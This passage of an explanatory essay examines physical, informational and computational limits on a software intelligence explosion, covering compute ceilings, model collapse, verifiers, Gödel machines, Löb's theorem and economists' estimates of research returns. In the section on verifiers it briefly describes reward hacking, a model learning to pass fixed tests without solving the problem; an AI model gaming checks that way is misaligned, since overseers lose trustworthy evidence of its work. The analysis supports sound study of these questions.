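This upper limit comes from steps that must happen one after another. Suppose a network has 100 blocks of layers, and each update to its parameters (adjustable numbers) needs 400 matrix multiplications in sequence. Each multiplication takes at least 9 millionths of a second, including communication, so an update takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second, and three months allows at most about 2.2 billion updates. If each update uses 4 million tokens (short pieces of text), the network can train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A standard rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a network of about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.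 Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 2 × 10³¹ operations in total.

Better connections between chips might raise these limits up to a hundredfold. Changes to the training method could raise them more. If larger models could learn efficiently from much larger batches of text at each update, training runs could reach 3 × 10³³ operations before chips start to lose time, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. The limit therefore depends partly on software, which AI researchers would be trying to improve.

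The same formula also constrains generation time, because the largest possible run shrinks with the square of its duration. Cutting the duration from three months to one day lowers the upper limit about 8,000-fold, to roughly 3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is still well above the largest run of 2024, so communication delays alone would not have stopped a developer with enough chips from completing that run within a day.

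### Power and chips

Power and cost limit how many chips a developer can use. A gigawatt would run about 1.4 million H100s if none of the power went to cooling or other equipment. At full speed, which real training runs don't reach, these chips would perform about 10²⁸ operations in three months. That is close to the scale at which moving data becomes a problem. At that speed, they would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest in 2024, in about 19 hours. A run of 10³⁰ operations in three months would take about 90 gigawatts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that it would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

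The chips cost much more than the electricity to run them. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculated that running it continuously for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity at American industrial prices. For the 1.4 million chips, that is about $43 billion for hardware and $4 billion for five years of power. However cheap the electricity is, a developer still needs a grid connection to use it.

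For a software explosion, the supply of power and chips sets only the size of the fixed stock that it starts with.

### What a ceiling rules out

If greater capability always requires more computation, capability cannot become infinite, because a finite amount of matter and energy can perform only a finite number of operations a second. The speed of light also prevents computing power from growing exponentially forever, because the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outgrows that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expansion beyond it would be slow and cubic.

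Thorstad counts physical limits among his reasons for doubting sustained growth, but a limit can be too far away to prevent an explosion. Suppose capability A follows the growth equation dA/dt = 0.1 × A^p, with time in years, until growth stops abruptly at 200 times the starting level. With p = 2, capability reaches this ceiling 18 days before the equation would have made it infinite, so almost all of the explosion still happens.

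A distant ceiling is also no evidence that progress will be fast. Reaching the same 200-fold ceiling takes 53 years with p = 1 and 263 years with p = 0.5. Lloyd estimated that his ultimate laptop was forty orders of magnitude faster than the computers of his day, a gap that would take 250 years to close at the rate of Moore's law. He thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

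The room for improvement on a fixed stock of chips depends on the minimum number of operations a task needs, not on how close the chips are to their physical limits. If a program uses a billion operations for a task that needs only a thousand, better software could make it a million times faster on the same chip.

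## Informational and computational limits on self-improvement

A better program can exist even if no one can find it. Several theorems limit what a machine can generate, learn or prove from its own resources, and sceptics cite some of them as reasons AI systems could not keep improving themselves. The theorems are correct, but each has assumptions that a real research project may not meet, and some limit quantities that have little to do with ability.

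### The information in a closed program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a billion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a billion bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

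If a program f turns x into something new, anyone can print the result by running the shortest program for x and then running f. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the resulting bound as

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a fixed constant. Similar reasoning covers a program that rewrites itself and receives no input. To recreate its state after t steps, one needs only the original program and the number t, which takes roughly log₂ t bits to write down. For 10²⁴ steps, that is about 80 bits. A closed system that starts as a million-bit program will therefore still have a complexity of barely more than a million bits after 10²⁴ steps, however often it has rewritten itself.

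The proof assumes that the program receives no data, user messages, truly random numbers or any other input. It does not show that the program's abilities are fixed, because complexity measures the length of a description, and a short description can generate a great deal. A short program can print every possible book, one after another. Some of those books contain correct proofs of theorems that nobody has yet proved, but finding them is hard. Hutter points out that a library of all possible books has no information content.

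### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, and no human games. After thousands of hours of computation on Google's AI chips, it played at a superhuman level and its network held megabytes of information. Finzi and colleagues treat this as a puzzle for information theory. Measured by complexity, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because its network can't be much more complex than the rules, the learning program and any random numbers used in training combined.

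Training repeated the same loop. For each position, the network proposed moves and estimated who would win. A search program used this output to look several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. At the end of each game, the rules determined the winner. The learning algorithm then adjusted the network to predict both the search's choices and the game's result, which made the next search stronger.

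Perfect chess requires even less information than AlphaZero's network seems to contain. A program of perhaps a few thousand characters could follow every line of play to the end of the game and pick the best move, but no existing computer could finish the calculation. AlphaZero's network stores the results of past calculation in a form that lets the system find good moves with little computation. Training improved how well the system could play with a given amount of computation per move, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure that improvement because it ignores running time.

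Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to the same assumption, that the observer has unlimited computing power. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited compute can learn from data. Roughly, they look for the model that runs within a time limit and gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the size of that model.

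One experiment tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Language models were trained to predict what a row would look like after 48 updates. With rule 15, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish its output from random noise. With rule 54, their errors kept falling during training, and they learned a lot of structure. All three rules can be specified in eight bits, so program length does not explain the difference.

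Computation can therefore create something worth learning, but how much depends on the problem. Finzi and colleagues also warn that data with high epiplexity may not be useful for a particular task. Chess was a favourable case because its rules are exact and every game ends with an undisputed result. AlphaZero shows that little information need not mean little ability, but it does not show that self-play would work for every skill.

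### What data can reveal about the world

The data-processing inequality concerns facts that a system has to learn from evidence. Let W be some uncertain fact, X the data about it, and Y anything computed from X. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the records of a drug trial leave it uncertain whether the drug causes strokes, no analysis of those records can extract more about the question than they contain. A more intelligent analyst faces the same limit.

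The inequality holds only while Y depends on W through X alone, a condition that a second trial breaks. The limit also depends on all the information in the data, which may be far more than anyone has extracted. For example, the product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. A closed AI system might similarly improve for a long time by extracting more from data that people already have.

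*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) describes a test that expanded the search while keeping the data fixed. Each of 48 hidden rules generated a string of bits, and several methods used the first 16 bits to predict the next 64. Increasing the maximum length of the candidate rules from 4 to 26 bits raised the best method's accuracy to 75%. A small neural network trained on the same 16 bits reached 54%, little better than guessing. The comparison favors the search methods because their 11,250 candidate rules included the right one, and the network had no such list. But the test does show that extra computation can improve predictions from the same data.

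The inequality hardly applies in mathematics. The 10³⁰th digit of π carries no information in this sense, because the definition of π fully determines it, yet nobody knows what it is. The same is true of whether a conjecture follows from the axioms, or whether a faster algorithm exists for an exactly stated problem. Finding out takes computation but no new data.

### Models trained on their own output

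A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. If developers train each new model on the previous model's output, quality can fall with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. Zenil reports that in early experiments the rarest kinds of material disappeared first.

Sampling alone can make a model lose rare topics when it trains on its predecessor's output. Suppose one in 1,000 of the predecessor's texts mentions a rare disease, and the new model trains on 1,000 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. If the new model then never mentions it, none of its successors trained the same way will either.

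The loss can be slow, however. In the simplest version of the process, each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N texts from the previous generation. The chance that two randomly chosen texts differ then shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. This chance takes 693 generations to halve with samples of 1,000 texts, and about 693,000 with samples of a million. The hundredfold rise in Chalmers' argument needed 49 generations of 10% gains, so sampling loss need not prevent such a rise if the samples are large. Real models also make copying errors, which can do damage much sooner.

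Zenil describes the mixture of real and artificial data with an equation. If α is the share of training data that comes from outside the model, and the new model fits its data perfectly, then

new model = α × real distribution + (1 − α) × old model

Each generation retains a fraction 1 − α of the previous generation's error, so with α = 0.1, about 10% of the original error remains after 22 generations. Keeping real data in the mixture therefore prevents collapse in this idealised case, and Zenil cites experiments in which degradation could be avoided as long as real data kept accumulating. However, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding that even a tiny proportion of artificial data can stop larger training sets from bringing further gains. The two findings are compatible because real data can keep a model from getting worse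 without letting it improve as much as it would have on real data alone.

In an early version of his paper, Zenil made the stronger claim that a system becoming steadily more autonomous would need less and less outside signal, so α would fall towards zero and the model would collapse. But a shrinking α is not enough to cause collapse. If α is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, and the fit is perfect, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations. If α is zero from the start, a perfect fit changes nothing, so the model neither collapses nor improves. Collapse also requires errors in each generation, such as those from limited samples, which build up as the influence of the real data weakens.

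A later version of the paper accepts that exact self-training leaves a model unchanged, and calls it misleading to equate autonomy with collapse. A highly autonomous system could design its own experiments and learn from the results. The remaining claim is that generating data and retraining on it do not by themselves improve a model. This is well supported but much weaker than the paper's subtitle, which says the singularity is not near without a different kind of AI.

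Zenil's second experiment compares learning with and without outside facts. Three programs saw the first eight bits produced by a hidden rule and had 14 rounds to identify it. One added its own predictions to its evidence. Another received the true value of a randomly chosen bit each round. The third requested the bit on which its leading candidate rules disagreed most.

| Source of new evidence | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Exact rule found |
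|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 54% | 1 of 48 |
| True value of a random bit | 99% | 42 of 48 |
| True value of the most disputed bit | 100% | 48 of 48 |

The ranking follows almost directly from the design, since the first program never received a new fact. But that program's beliefs agreed perfectly with its evidence in every round, so a check for internal consistency would not have revealed that it was learning nothing. The program that chose its questions well needed about five rounds on average, compared with about seven for the one that received random bits.

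### What a verifier adds

All the results on collapse concern models trained on all of their own output. Developers can instead keep only the good output, if they can recognise it. One way to do this is with a verifier, a procedure that checks a proposed answer without relying on the model's own assessment. A proof checker confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, a compiler rejects programs that break the rules of the language, and the rules of chess determine who won.

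Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem correctly 10% of the time. Retraining it on all its answers would leave it at 10% at best. But if it makes 20 independent attempts at each problem, there is an 88% chance that at least one is right. A perfect checker can pick out the right answers, and the model can improve by training on them. The improved model can then attempt harder problems, which is roughly how AlphaZero advanced. The checker doesn't help if the model never produces a right answer.

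Each pass-or-fail verdict on a model's attempt gives the model some new information. When a pass and a failure are equally likely, the verdict provides one bit. When only one attempt in 1,000 passes, the average verdict provides about 0.011 bits, so it takes almost 90 checks to gain a single bit. This is one reason learning by trial and error takes many attempts when success is rare.

Checker errors also do more damage on harder problems. The table shows what share of accepted answers is correct, assuming the checker accepts every correct answer.

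| Right answers before checking | Checker accepts no wrong answers | Accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 69% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 2% |

A checker that wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers is useful in the top row of the table and nearly worthless in the bottom row. A system that improves by attempting ever harder problems would move down the table, unless its checker or its own success rate improved too. Training also tends to reward answers that exploit the checker's mistakes. For example, a model that gets credit for passing a few fixed tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem. Zenil argues that open-ended subjects have no perfect checker, and that a checker which is itself a trained model can collapse along with the model it judges. The table shows that an imperfect checker can still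 help, but it is reasonable to worry that the checker and the model will share errors.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the ways AI systems judge their own progress, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its work at the bottom. They observed that systems with stronger verification tended to show stronger self-improvement. This is a correlation across very different projects, all classified by one person, and problems with good verifiers may also be easier in other respects. They add that a verifier doesn't evaluate the goal itself. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving.

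### Self-knowledge and proof

A system might also improve itself by reasoning about its own code. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann argued that machines above some critical size could build successors more complex than themselves, and that the process could "become explosive". He thought the old intuition that a machine can only build something simpler than itself was true only below that size. Zhang and colleagues apply his idea to AI. They rely on the logician Stephen Kleene's theorem that a program can obtain its own complete source code and compute with it, so self-inspection involves no paradox.

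They then prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. For any program P, there could be a modification that runs P in the background and activates a valuable speed-up only if P eventually stops. This modification is an improvement exactly when P stops. A procedure that judged all modifications correctly could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result still allows a lot of self-improvement, because a system can restrict itself to modifications it can test.

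Zhang and colleagues also hypothesize that sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement may require a system to hold a sufficiently complete description of itself, and they see no evidence that current language models do. This hypothesis has little force against Good's kind of loop, in which a system designs a successor, because an AI system can read the program that trains the next model without being able to inspect its own network.

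Computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the strictest version of improvement through proof. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) describes a machine that starts with software for its task and a set of axioms describing its hardware, that software, the available information about its environment, and the goal it should maximise. A proof searcher works through pairs of proofs and programs. When it finds a proof that running the paired program would rewrite the machine in a way that serves the goal better, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite can replace any part of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

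Schmidhuber proved that each rewrite a Gödel machine makes to its own code is globally optimal. According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), this is because the machine must first prove that making the rewrite is better than continuing to search for another. The theorem assumes that the axioms are true, and "optimal" means optimal given what the machine can prove. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite, let alone a rapid series of them.

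Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits self-improvement that relies on proof. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. *Goedel Machines* acknowledges that even a machine with unlimited computing power must therefore ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. A realistic machine must also ignore those whose proofs are too long to find. Neither restriction applies to a developer who tries a change and keeps it if it works.

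Löb's theorem (1955) makes it harder for an AI system to prove that its successor is safe when both reason from the same axioms. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true", then it can prove S. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI system might build a successor only after proving that the successor will act safely. If the successor will take any action it can prove safe from the same axioms, the parent has to prove that no unsafe action can be proved safe from those axioms. Löb's theorem blocks the direct way of proving this.

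The parent can still prove the soundness of a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, so each generation would need weaker axioms than the one before. Such a chain can be long but not endless. A designer could start with 49 extra axioms, each asserting that the system below it is sound, and drop one in each of 49 generations, but would have to accept those axioms without proof. Löb's theorem limits formal guarantees about successors and has no bearing on whether they are more capable.

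### Search, exponential costs and AIXI

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any generally better method of search. Suppose each of three doors may or may not hide a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. Whatever order a searcher opens the doors in, the first prize appears behind the first door opened in four arrangements, the second in two and the third in one, and the remaining arrangement has no prize. More generally, if all possible problems are equally likely, every search method that never checks the same place twice does equally well on average.

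Almost all the problems in the theorem's average have no pattern at all, whereas physics, language and computer programs are full of patterns that a searcher can use. For example, a searcher that knows the third door rarely hides a prize does better by leaving it until last. The theorem does show that no system can learn without some built-in assumptions about which patterns to expect, but it does not establish how much better than today's methods a system with good assumptions could be.

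Exponential growth in computing time is a more serious limit. In a chess position with 30 legal moves for each player, looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine by 30. A computer a million times faster could look only about four moves further, counting each side's moves separately. For chess on ever larger boards, mathematicians have proved that any program that plays perfectly must sometimes take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. For many other important problems, no fast method is known, but nobody has proved that none exists. Such a proof would settle the P = NP question that McDermott raised.

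These results concern exact solutions in the worst case. Good approximate solutions may take much less computation, and the cases people care about may not be among the hardest. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess extremely well without having solved the game. But the results do rule out the hope that enough intelligence would make every problem easy, because a superintelligence would face the same computational limits as everyone else.

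AIXI, the agent with the top score on Hutter's measure of intelligence, would need unlimited computation, so no computer can run it. At each step, it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so a program 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Even trying every program of up to 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, would mean running 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs. At 10¹⁵ programs a second, this would take 80 million years. AIXI sets an upper bound on intelligence by Hutter's measure, but that bound can't be used to estimate how much better software could become on existing chips.

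Hutter also asked what would explode if computing power did. He imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world. If extra computing power sped up the minds and their world equally, the minds would notice only that events outside seemed slower. If it were used to create more minds, each would be no more intelligent than before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he saw no clear sign that larger groups make better decisions. If the extra power sped up the minds relative to their world, they could think longer about each observation and make better decisions, probably up to a limit set by how much they had observed.

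Hutter also considered the software-only case, in which computing power is fixed, and wrote that an intelligence explosion there "even with algorithmic improvements seems implausible". He offered no theorem or calculation to support this. Part of his reasoning is that a program does not become more intelligent by giving the same answers faster. But he notes elsewhere in the paper that many AI algorithms give better answers when they have more time. For those algorithms, more efficient software also means better answers.

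### Closed models and closed computers

A model that learns only by imitating its own output can at best maintain its current ability. Good's argument does not rely on such a model, because his machines improve by designing successors. A computer that receives no outside information can do much more than such a model if it also runs a verifier. AlphaZero needed nothing from outside once training began, and the bound on its information had no practical effect on its play. Such a system is limited by the computation that search requires and the range of questions its verifier can settle.

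A self-improving system must make measurements to learn facts about the outside world that it can't infer from its data. In AI research, a test run on existing chips is a measurement, so a data centre with no outside connection could keep making discoveries about neural networks, but it could not find out whether a drug is safe.

Any system will face unprovable truths, undecidable questions and problems that require exponential computation, however many experiments it runs. Human researchers have always worked under these limits and have still advanced computer science. For a system that can test its ideas, an explosion depends most on how many tests and how much compute each further improvement will take, which the theorems do not determine.

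## What the record of research says about diminishing returns

Economists have measured how much work each further improvement takes in fields with long records, such as computer chips, crops and medicine. The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), found that in almost every case each researcher contributed less and less to growth. This supports Thorstad's comparison of research to fishing in a pond. But in at least one of these fields, progress would have accelerated enormously if the number of researchers had grown along with their discoveries.

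### Chips, crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 people raise crop yields by 2% a year, and it later takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. They usually estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This method includes spending on equipment and gives less weight to weaker recruits, who earn less. They then test whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially, as many economic models assume.

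Computer chips are a clear example of diminishing returns to research. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Over the same period, research spending by Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments and dozens of other firms rose 18-fold after adjusting for wages. The industry therefore needed 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going, which means research productivity halved about every ten years.

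The size of the fall depends on which spending is counted. It is only eightfold if each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. It is 347-fold for Intel alone, but Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects one company's growth.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
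| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Deaths from cancer | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The crop rows count only research on seeds. Adding research on crop protection, such as pesticides and herbicides, reduces the fall for corn to 12-fold and turns the fall for cotton into a rise. For the two diseases, the output is years of life saved and the input is the number of scientific publications. Counting only publications that report clinical trials increases the fall for cancer from 1.2-fold to almost fivefold. Most of these choices change the size of the decline more than its direction.

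Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, calls exponential growth an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. According to the OECD, the choice of metric is central to the dispute over the paper. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. This is a fair objection to how the figures are described, but the figures themselves are what matter for an explosion.

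### When the product is a researcher

Falling research productivity does not rule out a software explosion, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Better corn varieties do not increase the number of corn researchers in this way.

Computer chips show how much faster the supply of researchers could grow than the difficulty of the work. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold. If the number of researchers had doubled with each doubling of density, it would also have risen three-million-fold, and growth in density would have accelerated long before that point.

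The value of r for chips is far above 1. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) estimates that β, the exponent that accounts for easy ideas running out in Jones's equation, is about 0.2 for chip density. With λ set to 1, r is about 5, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reports Davidson's earlier estimates of r, about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for the type of chip used in AI, and adds that both may be somewhat too high.

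The rate at which research productivity falls can therefore be misleading. Research productivity fell faster for chips (6.8% a year) than for the US economy as a whole (5.1%), yet r is about 5 for chips and only about 0.3 for the economy. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it may have fallen so quickly for chips because a sharp rise in research effort used up the easy ideas sooner. Their appendix implies an r between 0.16 and 0.26 for corn.

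These values vary so much that we can infer little about software from the average. The chip figure can't substitute for a software figure either, because denser chips can run additional AI researchers only after someone manufactures them.

### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. For chess they used Stockfish, a free program with frequent updates. Doubling Stockfish's computing time raises its rating by about 99 Elo points, so they counted each 99-point gain from better code as a doubling of software efficiency. They fitted a version of Jones's equation that allows for random noise and sudden jumps, choosing the values that made the actual record most probable.

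The other four fields had too little data for this method, so their estimates come from Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. With so few data points, the results depend partly on the starting range.

The table also includes three of the economic cases and Eth and Davidson's rough figure for algorithms in general. Progress would accelerate if r were above 1 and the output were itself research labour.

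| Field | Data | Method | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | Productivity and research spending, 1948–2014 | Jones's equation with λ = 1 | 0.32 | 0.25 ± 0.06 when λ can take any positive value |
| Corn yields | Yields and research spending, 1969–2009 | Jones's equation with λ = 1 | about 0.2 | 0.16 to 0.26, depending on which research counts |
| Chip density | Transistor counts and research spending, 1971–2014 | Jones's equation with λ = 1 | about 5 | 2.6 to 7.3, depending on which firms count |
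| Chess | Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Maximum likelihood | 0.8 | One large jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks |
| Image recognition | Compute needed for training, 2012–2022, and number of researchers | Bayesian | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | Bayesian | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers | Efficiency of programs that check whether a set of conditions can all hold | Bayesian | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
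| Linear programming | Efficiency of programs that find the best plan under constraints | Bayesian | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Algorithms in general | Median gain of 28% a year; about 7% a year more programmers and graduates | Ratio of growth rates | about 4 | Very rough |

The ranges in the four Bayesian rows are 90% intervals. Four of the five central estimates by Erdil and colleagues are above 1, but only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, because it is the closest of these fields to modern AI. Language models would be closer still, but for those Eth and Davidson could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which suggested that r is at least as high.

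### Why the estimates are uncertain

Researchers measure software efficiency by tracking how much compute a system needs to reach a fixed score on a test. The results vary widely. In work that Eth and Davidson review, OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. It found a doubling time of four months for Go and only 25 days for the video game Dota, though from data covering shorter periods. Across a broad range of older algorithms working on large data sets, close to half of the algorithm families had hardly improved in decades.

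Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts. In particular areas, these have often improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Another analysis found that the price of running a language model of given quality halved every 3.6 months, but part of that fall came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson use six months as a compromise. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, a doubling time of 5 months implies an r almost three times as high as one of 14 months, given the same growth in research.

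Capability is harder to measure than efficiency. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting GPT-3.5 to hold a conversation, and nobody can say how many doublings of efficiency that was worth. Because Forethought measures software in units of research labour, it has to estimate how many extra copies of a system would be equivalent to a gain in capability. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought uses 2, which doubles its estimate of r.

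The estimate of r also depends on which researchers one counts. Suppose software efficiency and the size of the leading teams both double every year, while the number of AI researchers worldwide doubles every three years. Then r is 1 if one counts only the leading teams and 3 if one counts all AI researchers. Small groups in new fields usually grow fastest because they start from almost nothing, and the average quality of their researchers may change as well.

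Even an exact count of researchers would not show that they caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues refitted Bloom's data on the US economy without assuming a value for λ. Research input and productivity had risen together so smoothly that 67 years of data provided about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity. They concluded that believing more researchers drove US growth requires reasons beyond these data.

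This problem is at least as serious for software, where the records are shorter and compute grew along with the number of researchers. If much of the progress came from larger experiments, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the estimates of r imply.

### Adjusting r for a fixed stock of chips

Eth and Davidson first raise the estimate for image recognition to a best guess of between 1 and 4, to allow for gains in capability and for improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because a software explosion could not draw on growing compute. Acceleration would be the clear expectation under the first range, but it is uncertain under the second.

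Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which appeared five months later, in August 2025, breaks the adjustment into steps.

| Step | Basis | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | Historical data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable systems | Judgement, from the two kinds of study above | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after training | Judgement | 4 |
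| Compute for experiments stops growing | Judgement | 3 |
| Researchers cannot try algorithms at new, larger scales | Ratio of two measured doubling times | 1.7 |
| Progress before 2030 uses up some of the easy ideas | Assumed distance to the limits of software | 1.2 |

The fifth step is the most informative because it uses a difference between two sets of measurements. Epoch AI had found that image-recognition efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI had found that it doubled every 16. OpenAI had held the level of performance fixed, which leaves out algorithms that help only on larger machines. Researchers may have kept finding easy improvements partly because each increase in compute let them work at a scale nobody had tried before. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of ideas would disappear, so Forethought multiplies r by 9/16.

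The upward adjustments multiply r by about 2.9 and the downward ones by about 0.3, so they nearly cancel. The final estimate of about 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 but much less certain. If any one adjustment were 25% too high, r would be below 1. Forethought also calculated r for efficiency alone, without converting capability into extra copies, and got a value between 1 and 2. That calculation doesn't lower r to account for fixed compute, so it doesn't confirm the estimate of 1.2.

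Progress could be fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r at 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold within a year before progress becomes much slower. With r at 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. (These examples ignore duplicated work, which would make the pace change more gradually in both cases.)

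### How far software could improve

An acceleration with r above 1 ends when software nears the best that existing chips can run. Forethought estimates the distance to that limit in two stages, starting from the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

The first stage compares that system with a person. Estimates put a human brain's lifetime learning at about 10²⁴ operations. Forethought assumes that training the AI system takes 10²⁸, so software could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, the range is from 100 to a million times.

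The second stage estimates how far human learning is from the best possible. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in perhaps a billion pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter that developers use for language models, it has far too little data for its size. A smaller network trained on more data might match it with 10 to 100,000 times less computation. Forethought then multiplies this by further guesses:

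- 3 to 10 times for studying only relevant material
- 3 to 300 times for better teaching material
- 3 to 100 times for escaping the brain's physical constraints
- 3 to 10 times for combining the advantages of the most able people
- 3 to 30 times for a better learning algorithm
- 3 to 10 times for sharing thoughts directly instead of through language

The product of these factors is between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Forethought lowers the top figure to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap. Including the first stage brings the total gain to between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶. In recent years, better software and more hardware have together raised the effective compute used in training about tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

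These numbers are mostly guesses, as the paper acknowledges, and the rule for language models may not apply to brains. The largest documented gain Forethought cites is about a hundredfold over three years, for training a system equal to OpenAI's GPT-2. Forethought's lowest estimate of the remaining room for improvement is 10,000 times larger than that. Forethought notes that Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold gain in algorithms. The comparison with the brain suggests that today's training methods are far from the limit, but it does not show that AI researchers could find better ones without more chips.

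### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought combines these estimates. It starts when a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, multiplying research labour by 900. It assumes that from then on, compute stays constant and people cause no further delays.

Having 30 times as many AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would speed up software progress by less than 900 times, because they would duplicate some work and have to share the same chips. Forethought uses a version of Jones's equation in which labour makes up half of the research input and λ is 0.6. The larger number of researchers then speeds up progress 2.8 times and the faster thinking another 5.5 times, or about 15 times in total. Five AI researchers who were surveyed expected overall AI progress to become between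 2 and 20 times faster, which averages out at about 10 times for software. The simulation uses a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. At that median, software that had been doubling every three months would double about every 11 days.

The simulation varies r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It also varies how much extra researchers speed up progress. At the median, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.23 times as fast.

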